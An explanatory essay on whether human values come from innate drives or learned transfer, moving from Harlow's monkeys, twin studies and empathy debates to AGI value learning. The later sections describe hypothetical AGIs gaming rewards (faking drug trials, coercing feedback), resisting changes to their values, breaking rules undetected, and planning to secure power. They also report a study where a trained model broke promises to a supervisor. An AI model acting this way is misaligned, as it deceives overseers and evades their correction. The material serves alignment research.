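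Harry Harlow, who ran a monkey laboratory at the University of Wisconsin, tested the theory on eight newborn macaques. Each lived in a cage with two heated artificial mothers, one made of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, the other of bare wire mesh. Four of the infants got their milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire mother. If the theory were right, the infants fed by the wire mother would come to love it.

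The infant monkeys that drank from the wire mother preferred the cloth mother, as did those that drank from the cloth mother. Harlow's comparisons with a later group imply that the infants spent about 18 hours a day on the cloth mother and less than an hour and a half on the wire one. The infants that drank from the wire mother lost interest in her as they got older, even though every feed paired her with milk. The preference for cloth lasted throughout the 165 days of testing.

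The infants also went to the cloth mother for safety. *Love in Infant Monkeys* (Harlow, 1959) reports that when a mechanical teddy bear marched towards them beating a drum, they overwhelmingly ran to the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them. In an unfamiliar room, her presence halved their signs of distress, while the wire mother gave no comfort. After a few sessions with the cloth mother, they would explore the room and come back to her between trips.

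This is strong evidence against the milk theory, even with only eight animals, but it doesn't refute the transfer hypothesis. Soft touch is a physical comfort, so a defender can add it to the list of basic rewards and say that the cloth mother gained her value from it. One of Harlow's later tests even supports this. He put the cloth mother inside a clear plastic box, where the monkeys could see her but not touch her. They were upset at first, then settled down and explored the room from the box, nearly as calm as when they could cling to her. The sight of her had become comforting. (These tests lasted only a few minutes and came a month apart, so they can't show how long the effect would have survived without any contact.)

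Softness also gave the monkeys only part of what they needed for a normal social life. Harlow later found that monkeys raised with a cloth mother and no companions often could not mate or look after their own young.

Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, isolated mice and then reunited them with others. The mice sought more contact than usual, much as a hungry animal eats more. One set of neurons in the hypothalamus was active during isolation and promoted the search for company, and another became active on reunion and reduced the need. Some strains of mice reacted to isolation much more strongly than others. Here too, touch was necessary to satisfy the need for company.

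Byrnes's theory places many of the innate drives in the hypothalamus, and a need for company that builds up and subsides resembles hunger. This makes it likely that mammals have some drive for company that doesn't come from food. It is weaker evidence about friendship, because a lonely person often isn't satisfied by just anyone's company, as a lonely mouse may be by almost any other mouse's.

### Curiosity in animals that gain nothing by it

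Monkeys will also work just for the chance to look at something or take it apart. In *Learning Motivated by a Manipulation Drive* (1950), Harlow, Harlow and Meyer put a mechanical puzzle in the cages of four rhesus monkeys and gave them no reward for opening it. Over twelve days, the monkeys became good at taking it apart.

An adult monkey's curiosity, though, may come from having learned long ago that poking at things sometimes turns up food. That explanation is much harder to believe of a newborn, which has hardly had time to learn that looking around leads to milk. Robert Butler had shown that adult monkeys in a dimly lit box would keep opening a door for hours just to look out. Harlow gave infants a similar box and saw the same behaviour on their first day of testing. One did it at three days old, within its first half hour in the box.

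By six or seven weeks of age, infants who had lived with both artificial mothers opened the door about as often to see the cloth mother as to see another infant monkey. They looked at the wire mother no more often than at an empty box. Infants raised without either mother looked at the cloth and wire mothers equally. As the separate-drives hypothesis predicts, the infants wanted to look at things almost from birth, and experience determined which things they wanted to look at.

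*Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009) links the desire for information to neurons that respond to food and water. Thirsty monkeys could choose to see a cue that showed, a few seconds early, whether they would get a large or a small drink. They came to prefer seeing it, even though their choice had no effect on the drink. Dopamine neurons that signalled how much water to expect also responded to the prospect of information.

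A plain temporal-difference learner would have no such preference. Suppose the large drink is worth 1, the small one 0, and they are equally likely. A cue that reveals nothing has a value of 0.5. An informative cue has a value of 1 half the time and 0 the other half, which also averages 0.5. Something other than the expected amount of water must have made the information attractive. A drive for information could explain this, but the monkeys may also have enjoyed looking forward to a large drink once they knew it was coming. The experiment shows that dopamine neurons can treat information as valuable, but the three-day-old monkey is better evidence that some of that value is innate.

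Byrnes doubts that a general curiosity drive could fully explain what interests people. A learner that found every new pattern rewarding might spend its life studying the colours of pebbles. He thinks people also have innate circuits that draw their attention to faces and speech, which would make them curious about other people early on. One critic replies that an animal with a general drive to influence its surroundings would learn by itself that other people are important, and would come to want status in the same way. If so, one innate drive could produce several of the values that Byrnes would explain separately, though that drive would still be unrelated to food or comfort.

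### What twin studies can settle

If values depend on innate drives, people with similar genes should tend to have similar values. They do, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that is associated with genetic differences. Byrnes explains in *Heritability* that having two arms is hardly heritable, because most people without two arms lost one in an accident. Divorce is heritable because genes affect personality and looks, even though there is no gene for divorce itself.

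Twin studies estimate heritability by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If the correlation between identical twins on some trait is r₁ and between fraternal twins is r₂, the simplest analysis gives

genes = 2(r₁ − r₂)

shared family environment = 2r₂ − r₁

everything else = 1 − r₁

If identical twins correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.25, the formula attributes half of the variation to genes, none to the shared family environment, and half to everything else. Studies of adults in rich countries often find roughly this split, including for personality. But the formula assumes that the effects of genes simply add up. If identical twins correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at only 0.15, it gives 0.7 for genes and −0.2 for the family, which is impossible. Byrnes thinks genes often affect personality in combination,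 and fraternal twins share only about a quarter of all pairs of genes. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used such findings to argue against shard theory in *The heritability of human values* (2022). He puts the heritability of political values and the main personality traits at about 40%, and lists moral and religious values as heritable too. Twito (2020), in a review of twin studies of values, likewise argues that people's environments can't account for all the differences in their values. Miller also argues that if genes supplied only a few simple rewards and experience shaped everything else, genetic influence should fade as experience accumulates, but it often grows. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and one study found that the heritability of how helpful and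 considerate children are also rose between the ages of two and seven.

Quintin Pope, one of shard theory's two authors, replied that he would have guessed a heritability of about 50% for values anyway. He argued that simple reward circuits can differ between people. Breeders have produced tame foxes by selection, which suggests to him that foxes inherit differences in what they find rewarding. He also wouldn't expect genetic influence to fade with age, because reward keeps shaping a person throughout life. Similarly, a new artificial learner acts at random whatever its reward function, and its behaviour increasingly reflects that function as it trains.

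Byrnes gives the example of Alice, whose innate drives would make authoritarian ideas appealing. If she never hears such ideas in a sheltered childhood, she won't hold them then. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, and will probably come across arguments that suit her. Her genes then predict her politics better at 40 than at 10, although she learned all her political opinions.

This reply seems right, so heritability estimates can't distinguish between the transfer and separate-drives hypotheses. If curiosity were 50% heritable, that could be because genes affect the strength of an innate curiosity drive, or because they affect how much people enjoy the praise and sweets that curious children get. Genes can also act through other people's behaviour. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that starved and bullied red-haired children. In that society, the genes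 for red hair would look like genes for low intelligence.

Twin and adoption studies are evidence against one version of the transfer hypothesis, in which parents create their children's values by rewarding some things and not others. If that were the main process, growing up in the same home should make children noticeably more alike, but on most measures of adult personality it hardly does. However, nearly all of these studies compare people within one culture, so they provide little evidence about the influences everyone in that culture shares, which Millidge considers most important.

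### Whether empathy comes free with learning

Friends seek each other's company and care how the other feels. Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that a brain like ours would develop this kind of care even if all its innate rewards were selfish. A brain can't experience the reward of every possible situation, so it has to learn a model that estimates the reward of new situations from their similarity to old ones. "I am in pain" and "Ahmed is in pain" have so much in common that a good model of the world will represent them in similar ways, so the estimate for one will carry over to the other. Evolution can then strengthen this basic empathy, or weaken it towards rivals and outsiders.

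Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) by comparing tofu with feta. They look alike and a person can pick up either with a fork, but nobody who has tried both likes feta because they like tofu. A child who had only eaten tofu might expect to enjoy feta until they tasted it. Similarly, a baby who loves hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. But the other person's hug brings the baby no pleasant touch, so the baby's brain soon learns to tell the two situations apart. Byrnes thinks this kind of spillover would last less than five minutes.

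A small calculation suggests that Byrnes is mostly right, though five minutes may be too short. Suppose a learner represents its own happiness with two features, "happiness" and "me", and Ahmed's with "happiness" and "Ahmed". The value of a situation is the sum of the weights on its features. All the weights start at 0, and each surprise changes the weights of the features present equally. The learner's own happiness brings a reward of 1, so "happiness" and "me" each end up with a weight of 0.5. Ahmed's happiness then has a value of 0.5 before it has brought the learner any reward, which is the empathy Millidge describes.

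The learner now observes that Ahmed's happiness brings it no reward. After enough experience of both situations, the weights settle at 1/3 for "happiness", 2/3 for "me" and −1/3 for "Ahmed". The learner no longer values Ahmed's happiness, but it still values a stranger's at 1/3 because it has no separate weight for the stranger yet. Once it has had the same experience with n people, it values the next stranger's happiness at 1/(n + 2), which is 0.1 after eight people and 0.01 after 98. This is nearly the opposite of friendship, since the learner would be mildly kind to strangers and indifferent to everyone it knew well.

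Millidge responds that the brain may supply actual reward when it responds to someone else's feelings, in which case there is no mistake to correct. In the calculation, if Ahmed's happiness did bring a reward of 0.5, the first estimate would be accurate and would last. But some mechanism would then have to supply that reward, and Byrnes's main point was that empathy needs such a mechanism.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that children could learn to value other people's happiness from ordinary life. Young children depend on other people, and happy people are more likely to feed and help them, so other people's happiness predicts a child's own rewards. Byrnes objects that people drop most of their childhood habits once these stop being useful. He didn't drive as a child, when it was illegal, but started without hesitation when he was old enough. Teenagers are notorious for not caring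 how their parents feel, even while they still depend on them. The commenter replies that kindness, unlike most childhood habits, stays useful in nearly every setting. That may be true, but kindness would then be a means to other rewards, and people would have little reason to be kind to someone who could never do anything for them.

Some experimental evidence supports transfer. USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, reports that in a study by its psychologists, people came to care more about someone whose happiness had coincided with rewards for themselves. The effect was subtle but continued after the rewards stopped, which is initial evidence that it passes the withdrawal test. Because the participants already had human social drives, the study shows that reward can influence whom people care about, but not whether it could create caring in a creature that had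 never cared about anyone.

Accurately simulating what another person feels doesn't determine how someone reacts to that feeling. A player who turns a losing game around with a clever move can picture the opponent's dismay very accurately, and will usually be delighted by it. This counts against another common argument, which is that people understand each other by simulating what the other person feels, and that the simulation makes them feel it too.

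### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes's alternative is a set of innate social drives. He proposed a brain circuit for them in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and summarises the result in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). Sympathy Reward is positive when a person thinks a friend is feeling good and negative when they think the friend is suffering. Approval Reward is the special case in which the friend's feelings are about the person themselves, such as admiration, which is pleasant to imagine, or ridicule, which is unpleasant. Both rewards change sign for enemies, so people enjoy their enemies' suffering and like to provoke them.

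These rewards depend on what a person is thinking, whereas the reward for eating depends on food in the mouth. The learning subsystem estimates how the friend feels, and the steering subsystem produces real reward based on that estimate. Byrnes agrees with Millidge that the brain represents one's own happiness and other people's in overlapping ways, and he thinks the innate circuit may use this overlap. In the calculation above, the circuit would supply the 0.5 that keeps Ahmed's happiness valuable.

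Learning still plays a large role. The innate part recognises people by rough signs such as faces, ways of walking, voices and soft touch. These signs reliably pick out family members and exclude bacteria, but many cases fall in between. Some people who see bees as little machines begin to care about them after reading an essay or noticing that their friends care. People can also avoid sympathy by not thinking about what someone feels, and *Social drives 1* (2025) traces Sympathy Reward from compassion to dehumanization.

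Approval Reward is even more flexible, because almost anything can win approval. Byrnes imagines two eight-year-old boys, one who has just read a book about trains and one who has read about dinosaurs. Trains and dinosaurs are already exciting because they are big, loud and slightly scary. At school each boy wants to tell the other what he has learned, because it feels good to impress a friend. Each comes to value his subject more because of his friend's reaction, and one of them may still love trains at 50. Byrnes also thinks that people come to imagine the approval of those they admire, and so take pride in being honest or knowledgeable even when nobody is watching.

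A reader of *Social drives 2* (2025) points out that approval can keep a custom going but doesn't explain how it started. People may look down on unfashionable clothes because their friends do, but somebody had to look down on them first. Byrnes answers that a social pattern can begin for other reasons, and people can then come to approve of it in its own right. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since nearly any value could have arisen that way.

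Both rewards are still hypothetical. They fit everyday experience well, and the mouse experiments make it more likely that people have innate social circuits of some kind, but nobody has found neurons in people that do what Byrnes describes.

### What psychopathy shows

Some people with psychopathy understand others' feelings very well and use that knowledge to manipulate them, without caring much about them. This combination would be hard to explain if care followed automatically from the ability to learn about rewards and people. On Byrnes's view, we would expect it in people whose innate social drives are weak or missing.

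The commenter who thinks that people learn kindness because it is rewarded says that many psychopaths learned their antisocial behaviour in abusive childhoods, where being nice got them nothing. Twin studies suggest that such childhoods are not the main cause of psychopathy. Viding and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds*, attributed about two thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and others to genes, and very little to the homes they shared with their twins.

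In the brain-imaging study *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (2013), Meffert and colleagues showed 18 offenders with psychopathy films of hands touching affectionately or causing pain. Brain regions that respond to a person's own touch and pain responded less to the films in these men than in other men. When the researchers asked the men to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. The men seem to have been capable of the overlap between self and other that Millidge describes, but to have shown it less when they weren't asked to empathize.

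Psychopathy would be a cleaner test if people with it lacked one drive and were otherwise typical, but many of them also react weakly to threats and learn poorly from punishment. Someone who feels little fear has little fear to carry over to other people, so Millidge's account could predict some of the same coldness. Still, they have human brains and mostly grew up in human families, and some became callous anyway. Whatever produces care in most people must depend on inherited details that general intelligence doesn't supply.

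### The mathematician and the Riemann hypothesis

Adults often want things that look far removed from any innate drive. Someone asked Byrnes why a mathematician who dreamed of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would refuse a drug that merely made them feel as if they had. Byrnes answered that the wish probably comes from curiosity and from the wish to be liked and admired, and guessed how such a mathematician would respond to several offers. (The example is older than the proof that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's AI, Claude, and released in November 2026.)

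| Offer | What the mathematician would get | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|---|
| A pill that leads to a great insight and wide admiration, but not to this proof | Discovery and admiration, probably through another problem | Accept |
| A false memory of having proved it | Neither | Refuse |
| A drug that gives the same good feeling | Neither | Refuse, as with cocaine |
| The proof in secret, with permission to take the credit | Admiration under false pretences | Some accept, some refuse |

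The refusals are less puzzling if the drives are for discovery and admiration rather than a pleasant feeling, since the drug and the false memory provide neither. Byrnes says opinions split over the secret proof because social rewards depend on how people see themselves, and many would be ashamed of admiration they hadn't earned.

The offer of another problem is the most useful one for testing whether the mathematician values the Riemann hypothesis for its own sake. If Byrnes is right that the mathematician would happily switch, the problem was only a way to satisfy curiosity and win admiration. Some people surely would switch, but someone who had worked on it for thirty years might refuse, just as they might refuse to exchange an old friend for an equally pleasant new one. That refusal would suggest that they had come to value the problem for its own sake. The answers in the table are guesses,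 and nobody has made such offers to a group of mathematicians.

Real events now provide a rough substitute. The hypothesis was proved in November 2026, so mathematicians can no longer work on it just to find out whether it is true or to be the first to prove it. A mathematician who kept looking for their own proof would be showing some attachment to the problem itself, unless they expected to learn something from the new proof or to impress their colleagues.

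### How much transfer explains

The evidence against a pure transfer hypothesis is stronger for curiosity than for friendship. A three-day-old monkey that keeps opening a door to look out has had almost no chance to learn that looking leads to other rewards, and soft touch can't explain the behaviour either. Transfer probably explains little of why people are curious at all. It explains much more of why one person is curious about trains and another about prime numbers, though talent, culture and the books available to them also play a part.

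Friendship is harder to divide into innate and learned parts. The wish for company probably has an innate basis, and so does some of people's concern for how others feel, although it isn't clear how much of that basis involves more than touch. Attachment to a particular friend has to be learned, and the obvious sources are shared pleasures, help and approval. So shard theory may be right about how particular attachments form, but by describing the innate rewards as crude, it leaves out the ones that friendship most depends on.

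Even with an innate drive, much can depend on the learner's history. The first infant monkey that Harlow raised on an artificial mother was born a month early, before the laboratory had designed a face, so its mother's head was a plain ball of wood. After 180 days Harlow gave the monkey two new cloth mothers with painted faces. The monkey turned both heads around to show their blank backs, did so again whenever someone turned them forward, and later removed the heads.

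## Whether learned values should stop updating

The designers of a brain-like AGI would have to decide whether its early values should last, as the preference of Harlow's monkey for a blank face did, or whether reward should keep correcting them for as long as the system runs.

Byrnes sets out this choice in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He pictures a brain-like AGI as running two learning algorithms at once. One learns how the world works, as when someone learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other changes what the AGI wants, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. Designers could slow down or switch off the second algorithm and leave the first running. Byrnes calls it over-sculpting when reward shapes an AGI's desires for too long, and under-sculpting when the shaping stops too soon. He thinks both are dangerous and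 doesn't claim to have a solution.

### If reward keeps correcting values

The danger of over-sculpting is specification gaming, or getting high reward in ways the designers did not intend. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward function, an AGI could kidnap people's families to force them to give good feedback. This can happen even when the learning works correctly, because reward functions have loopholes and an AGI whose values fit the function more closely will also fit its loopholes more closely.

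Suppose the medicine-finding AGI gets a reward of 1 for every successful trial. Honest trials succeed 60% of the time, so the value of running one settles at about 0.6. Then the AGI accidentally miscodes some patients' records, and a useless drug passes its trial. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of miscoding rises from 0 to 0.5. A second accident raises it to 0.75, and the planner now ranks miscoding above an honest trial. If the updates had stopped before the first accident, the planner would still have given miscoding a value of 0, even if the AGI had worked out that miscoded records get drugs approved.

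Byrnes's indifference to cocaine works in much the same way. His brain chooses between plans using its learned values, even when he knows that they poorly predict how the drug would feel, so he can remain indifferent to it indefinitely.

So a value that predicts reward incorrectly may be what the designers hoped for. If the AGI had come to value patients' recovery for its own sake, and reward no longer corrected that value, it would have no more interest in a faked trial than Byrnes has in cocaine. The cue-value transfer that looked like a failure in CoinRun would then protect the designers from an AGI that pursued reward itself.

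The extreme case of specification gaming is wireheading, in which an agent takes direct control of its own reward signal. Byrnes points out that the danger comes before the wireheading, while the AGI is still planning it. The AGI would expect people to notice and repair the fault, so a better plan would be to first secure its power supply or get rid of anyone who could interfere. He therefore doesn't want an AGI's values to match its reward function perfectly. But the values start out random, so they would be useless without any correction.

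### Values that protect themselves

Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become someone who craves them. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration, in which an agent avoids a situation because it expects the experience to change its desires. Avoiding cigarettes takes foresight about how his own learning works, whereas he lacks interest in cocaine just because he has never tried it.

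An AGI that understood its own training could do the same, and it would have options that people lack, such as editing its learning rate. This would be desirable if its values were good. The medicine-finding AGI might avoid situations in which faking a trial would be rewarded, so that it didn't learn to want to fake trials. But if it had already come to want the statisticians' signatures, it might just as carefully avoid anything that would remove that desire.

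Byrnes expects most AGIs to resist changes to their desires, at least if they care about the distant future. He imagines a man partway through a long disarmament project who is offered a drug that would make him perfectly content with the world as it is. The man would refuse, because if he were content he wouldn't finish the project. Byrnes treats this resistance as a strong tendency with exceptions, since plenty of people are glad their values have changed over the decades. One commenter doubts that the exceptions would apply to an AGI far smarter than any human, because ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them.

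An AGI may therefore prevent reward from changing its values, even if its designers want reward to keep correcting them. The values it preserves would depend on what it learned first, and so perhaps on accidents of training as small as a random seed. Byrnes considers this a fairly minor problem of under-sculpting. But it makes the AGI harder to reason about in advance than one that simply maximises reward, whose designers can at least study the reward function for loopholes.

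### Spiders and aliens

In many people, the mere thought of a spider sets off a racing heart. Garden spiders are harmless, and someone may meet thousands of them without the fear fading. Byrnes explains this by the way the steering subsystem treats some of its predictors. A Thought Assessor learns to forecast a bodily reaction, such as arousal, but it can also set off that reaction itself. Suppose it forecasts an arousal of 0.9 at the sight of a spider. If the steering subsystem judged the spider independently and found no danger, the error would be 0 − 0.9, and the fear would shrink. If it simply accepts the forecast, the arousal really is 0.9, and the error is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. There is nothing to learn from, however many spiders go by. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander calls this a trapped prior, and it can take carefully designed exposure therapy to undo one. (PVLV avoids the problem for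 cues by letting only actual or expected rewards train their values.)

In 2025, Byrnes thought that a similar pause in learning might help explain kindness. In his thought experiment, an all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button. On the first day, pressing it puts a slightly annoying speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away for anyone on Earth to ever observe, and in exchange Omega prevents 100,000 people from catching HIV. Byrnes presses it. The offers then get worse each day, until on the tenth day the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He refuses, even though nobody would ever know if he pressed it.

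He compares this with an AGI in a laboratory that sometimes breaks a rule without getting caught. The AGI starts with small, excusable cases, and because each one turns out well, it learns that undetected rule-breaking is generally a good idea. Byrnes also got away with pressing the button on the first day, so why doesn't he learn the same lesson?

His answer is that he didn't entirely get away with it. When he thinks about suffering aliens, the part of his reward function that produces compassion makes the thought unpleasant. The AGI's reward function, in contrast, depends only on what happens outside its head. Byrnes calls that kind of reward "behaviorist", and argues that it will lead a capable AGI to scheme. (He adds that depending on thoughts isn't enough to make a reward function safe. Curiosity depends on thoughts too, and he expects it to make alignment harder.)

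To explain how a brain can feel for aliens that have no faces and communicate by gurgling, Byrnes suggests that it has a learned detector of other people, which it trains only when real people are present. When nobody is there, the learning rate drops to zero but the detector keeps working, so it can respond to the idea of someone suffering. If training continued, the brain would gradually learn that absent people don't count, much as the learner in the earlier calculation stopped valuing Ahmed's happiness once it had brought no reward.

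One commenter suspects that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button, and thinks that most good behaviour comes more from the police and people's need for one another than from compassion. Byrnes agrees with nearly all of this. He cites human kindness only as proof that a learner can be kind when nobody is watching, and makes no claim about how common such kindness is.

He has since written, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, that he was wrong to associate paused updates with kindness. Pausing by itself produces things like phobias and risk aversion. The aliens are safe from him because his reward function responds to the right thing, in this case his belief about whether they are happy.

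Some made-up numbers show why the revision is correct. Suppose the bubble tea is worth 0.1 and the thought of the dead aliens is worth −1. Pressing the button then brings −0.9, so a learner that never stops updating will learn not to press it. Without compassion, pressing brings +0.1, so the same learner will learn to press. Pausing its updates at the start would keep the value of pressing at 0, leaving it indifferent. A pause can preserve an existing good reaction, as it may for the detector of other people, but it can preserve a fear of spiders just as well.

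Risk aversion is also easy to mistake for kindness. An AGI that was afraid of getting caught would behave very well for a time, but Byrnes thinks it would only be waiting for a plan it was sure would succeed. He considered whether his own honesty comes from the same fear, since he often pictures being caught when he is tempted to lie. But he pictures it even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, and he is hardly bothered by annoying people with an opinion he is confident in. He concluded that he is mostly protecting his pride in being honest and correct. This is introspection by one unusually scrupulous person, but it suggests asking whether a well-behaved AGI is motivated by anything more than fear of getting caught.

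### When the concepts change

The simplest way to stop over-sculpting would be to turn off all updates to an AGI's values after a set time. This works only if the AGI learns the intended value before it learns the loophole, and Byrnes doubts that it usually would. "Don't get caught misleading people" is probably easier to learn than "don't mislead people", because people get visibly annoyed when they catch the AGI misleading them. Stopping updates early would then leave the AGI valuing not getting caught.

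A commenter objects that an advanced AGI would avoid getting caught as a means to its longer-term plans, without directly valuing not getting caught. Byrnes answers that both can happen. A runner may avoid stubbing a toe because they have a marathon next week, or just because it hurts. Similarly, an AGI that had received a penalty every time people caught it might come to find getting caught unpleasant in itself.

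Even if value updates stopped at the right moment, the AGI would keep learning about the world, and the concepts its values attach to would change. Suppose it has learned to value human flourishing, and then considers talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Doing so fits some of what people mean by flourishing and conflicts with the rest. An unsure person would keep thinking about the case and checking it against their innate social reactions until they settled on a view. An AGI without such reactions, or whose reactions could no longer change its values, might form a preference more or less at random. It might instead dislike every option and do nothing, or replace its concept of flourishing with better concepts that had never acquired any value, and end up indifferent.

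Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because words like "flourishing" are partly synonyms for "good". When people ask whether a strange future would count as flourishing, they are partly asking whether they like it, so the concept seems to work well in new cases. The AGI would apply a learned pattern without that check.

Researchers disagree about how bad the result would be. Some expect a catastrophe as complete as the one they expect from specification gaming. Others expect an AGI that drifts off course gradually, or a future that is good but less good than it might have been. Byrnes leans towards catastrophe but admits he has no crisp argument for it. One commenter replies that today's language models, which reward has hardly over-sculpted, already extend human moral judgement to new situations rather well. Byrnes answers that the situations people test them on aren't really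 new, because the internet is full of science fiction and readers' reactions to it. This seems a fair point about the tests, but it also makes his worry hard to check, since any question a researcher can think of is likely to resemble something already written.

### Two dilemmas

By 2026 Byrnes had condensed the problem into two dilemmas. One, the visceral reaction updating dilemma, concerns an AGI that develops gut reactions from signals about what is good or honest. If it keeps learning from these signals, new technology will eventually take it into situations where they no longer match what the designers meant. If it stops, its understanding of the world will change until the old reactions no longer mean what they did.

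The value drift dilemma is whether to lock in an AGI's values, such as "torture is bad". If designers don't, they can't predict what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. Locking them in rules out moral progress and produces an AGI that may stop working properly when the world changes.

Byrnes says he repeatedly rejected an approach because of one side of these dilemmas, switched to another, and then rejected that because of the other side. He now thinks this was a mistake, because the same dilemmas apply to people and would do so even if AGI were impossible. If he has to choose, he mostly favours continued updating over locking values in. Human societies already work this way, and he thinks an AGI could use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it. He also hopes to put off the hardest cases by having an early AGI mainly think and advise people,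 though he concedes that hard thinking about philosophy could drastically change its concepts even without new technology.

Human values do seem to keep updating, and Byrnes thinks adult values depend much more on innate drives and current surroundings than on childhood. This is only partly reassuring, because people search for loopholes in their reward functions slowly and with limited means, and an AGI would search much faster. Drugs and sweets show what happens when people find a loophole. An AGI that deliberately preserves its important values is also limiting its own updates, as Byrnes does with cigarettes, so his appeal to foresight reintroduces the limits he had chosen against. The AGI would be better placed than its designers to judge which updates to refuse, but that helps only if its values are already good when it starts refusing.

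### Culture and argument also change values

Both dilemmas are about whether reward should keep changing values. Millidge, who traces most human values to culture, objects that culture reflects more than social instincts. Cooperation can benefit even selfish people, and careful reasoning can extend a feeling well beyond its original objects. Hardly anyone before the eighteenth century had moral intuitions resembling utilitarianism, the view that everyone's happiness counts equally. Some people now find it viscerally compelling because they have thought about it long enough to change their learned values.

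Instinct often failed when the victims were in plain sight. For most of history, people lived beside slaves and saw nothing wrong with slavery. Millidge says he would rather be ruled by a being with the morals of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's language models, than by a randomly chosen human. He also doubts that people are very good at extending their values to truly new situations, since an ancient Egyptian, for example, would think modern people terrible at worshipping Ra.

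Byrnes replies that people absorb culture because their innate drives make them want to, and that they do so selectively, especially from people they admire. Utilitarians draw on compassion, and xenophobes on other instincts. No movement has formed around whether trees have an odd or even number of leaves, because no instinct makes anyone care. He attributes Claude's good behaviour to imitating people, which he doesn't expect a brain-like AGI to do in the same way.

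The leaves example is a good argument that reasoning needs some innate concern to start from. It doesn't show that the starting point determines which values people end up with, and Byrnes says the outcome may be underdetermined. Millidge's point implies that designers could not keep an AGI's values fixed by switching off the updates from reward, because the AGI could still reason its way to new ones. This reasoning might also repair some of the damage, if an AGI whose concepts had shifted could reason about what its old values had been for.

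### What reinforcement learning does to language models

Researchers can't yet observe over-sculpting in a brain-like AGI, but they can study a language model as it goes through reinforcement learning. Reward adjusts the language model's behaviour directly, and the model has no critic to consult when comparing plans. Researchers can still use it to test whether further training on reward makes a learner pursue reward or something that merely accompanied it.

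Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied whether a model does what it thinks its grader rewards, the grader being the automated process that scores its answers. A model that serves its users and one that serves the grader behave identically as long as the two want the same thing. So the group gave a model false beliefs by training it on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a compact way of writing loops in computer code, and OpenAI's leadership preferred the ordinary way. A second copy read the reverse. The measure is

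grader gap = how often the first copy writes compact loops − how often the second copy does

If the first copy used compact loops 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The second copy is needed because reading so much about compact loops might itself make a model write more of them.

The group applied this to versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which had included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the gap grew as the run went on, while the models' preferences between other authorities, such as users and the law, changed comparatively little. The results on honesty were more striking. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish its task without it. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief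 Updates*, reports how often it broke the promise, from about 300 trials in each condition:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The measure also gave sensible results on models whose motives the experimenters had more reason to be confident about. When Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, trained an open model to cheat on tests, the model's mean gap on loops rose from 33 to 86 points.

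This fits Byrnes's prediction that more correction by reward brings an agent's aims closer to the reward itself, but it doesn't show that the late model wanted approval as an end. Højmark and colleagues say their definition also covers a model that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. They treat the grading process as another proxy, like the right-hand end of a CoinRun level. Unlike that proxy, it is very hard to remove by varying the training, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader gets full marks in every new environment.

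The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. That was one person's course project on a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result.

Training on reward can also spread things that have nothing to do with reward. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a trait that tended to accompany quality became more common too. A trait that tended to accompany poor quality became rarer. The paper uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe evolution. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level is

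change = covariance of reward and trait ÷ average reward

Suppose 10% of a model's answers begin with a compliment. These answers earn an average reward of 0.6, against 0.5 for the rest, only because the model compliments people on easier questions. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 and the average reward is 0.51, so the share of answers that begin with a compliment rises by about 1.8 points, to 11.8%. If the two average rewards stayed the same, about half of all answers would begin with a compliment after 12 rounds of training. The equation also gives a change of zero when no answer has the trait, however much reward the trait would have earned, which is why Byrnes can avoid cigarette addiction by never smoking.

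So the same training can produce both reward-seeking and attachment to proxies, and the balance may depend on how varied the training is. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety made reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even when it was very rare at the start.

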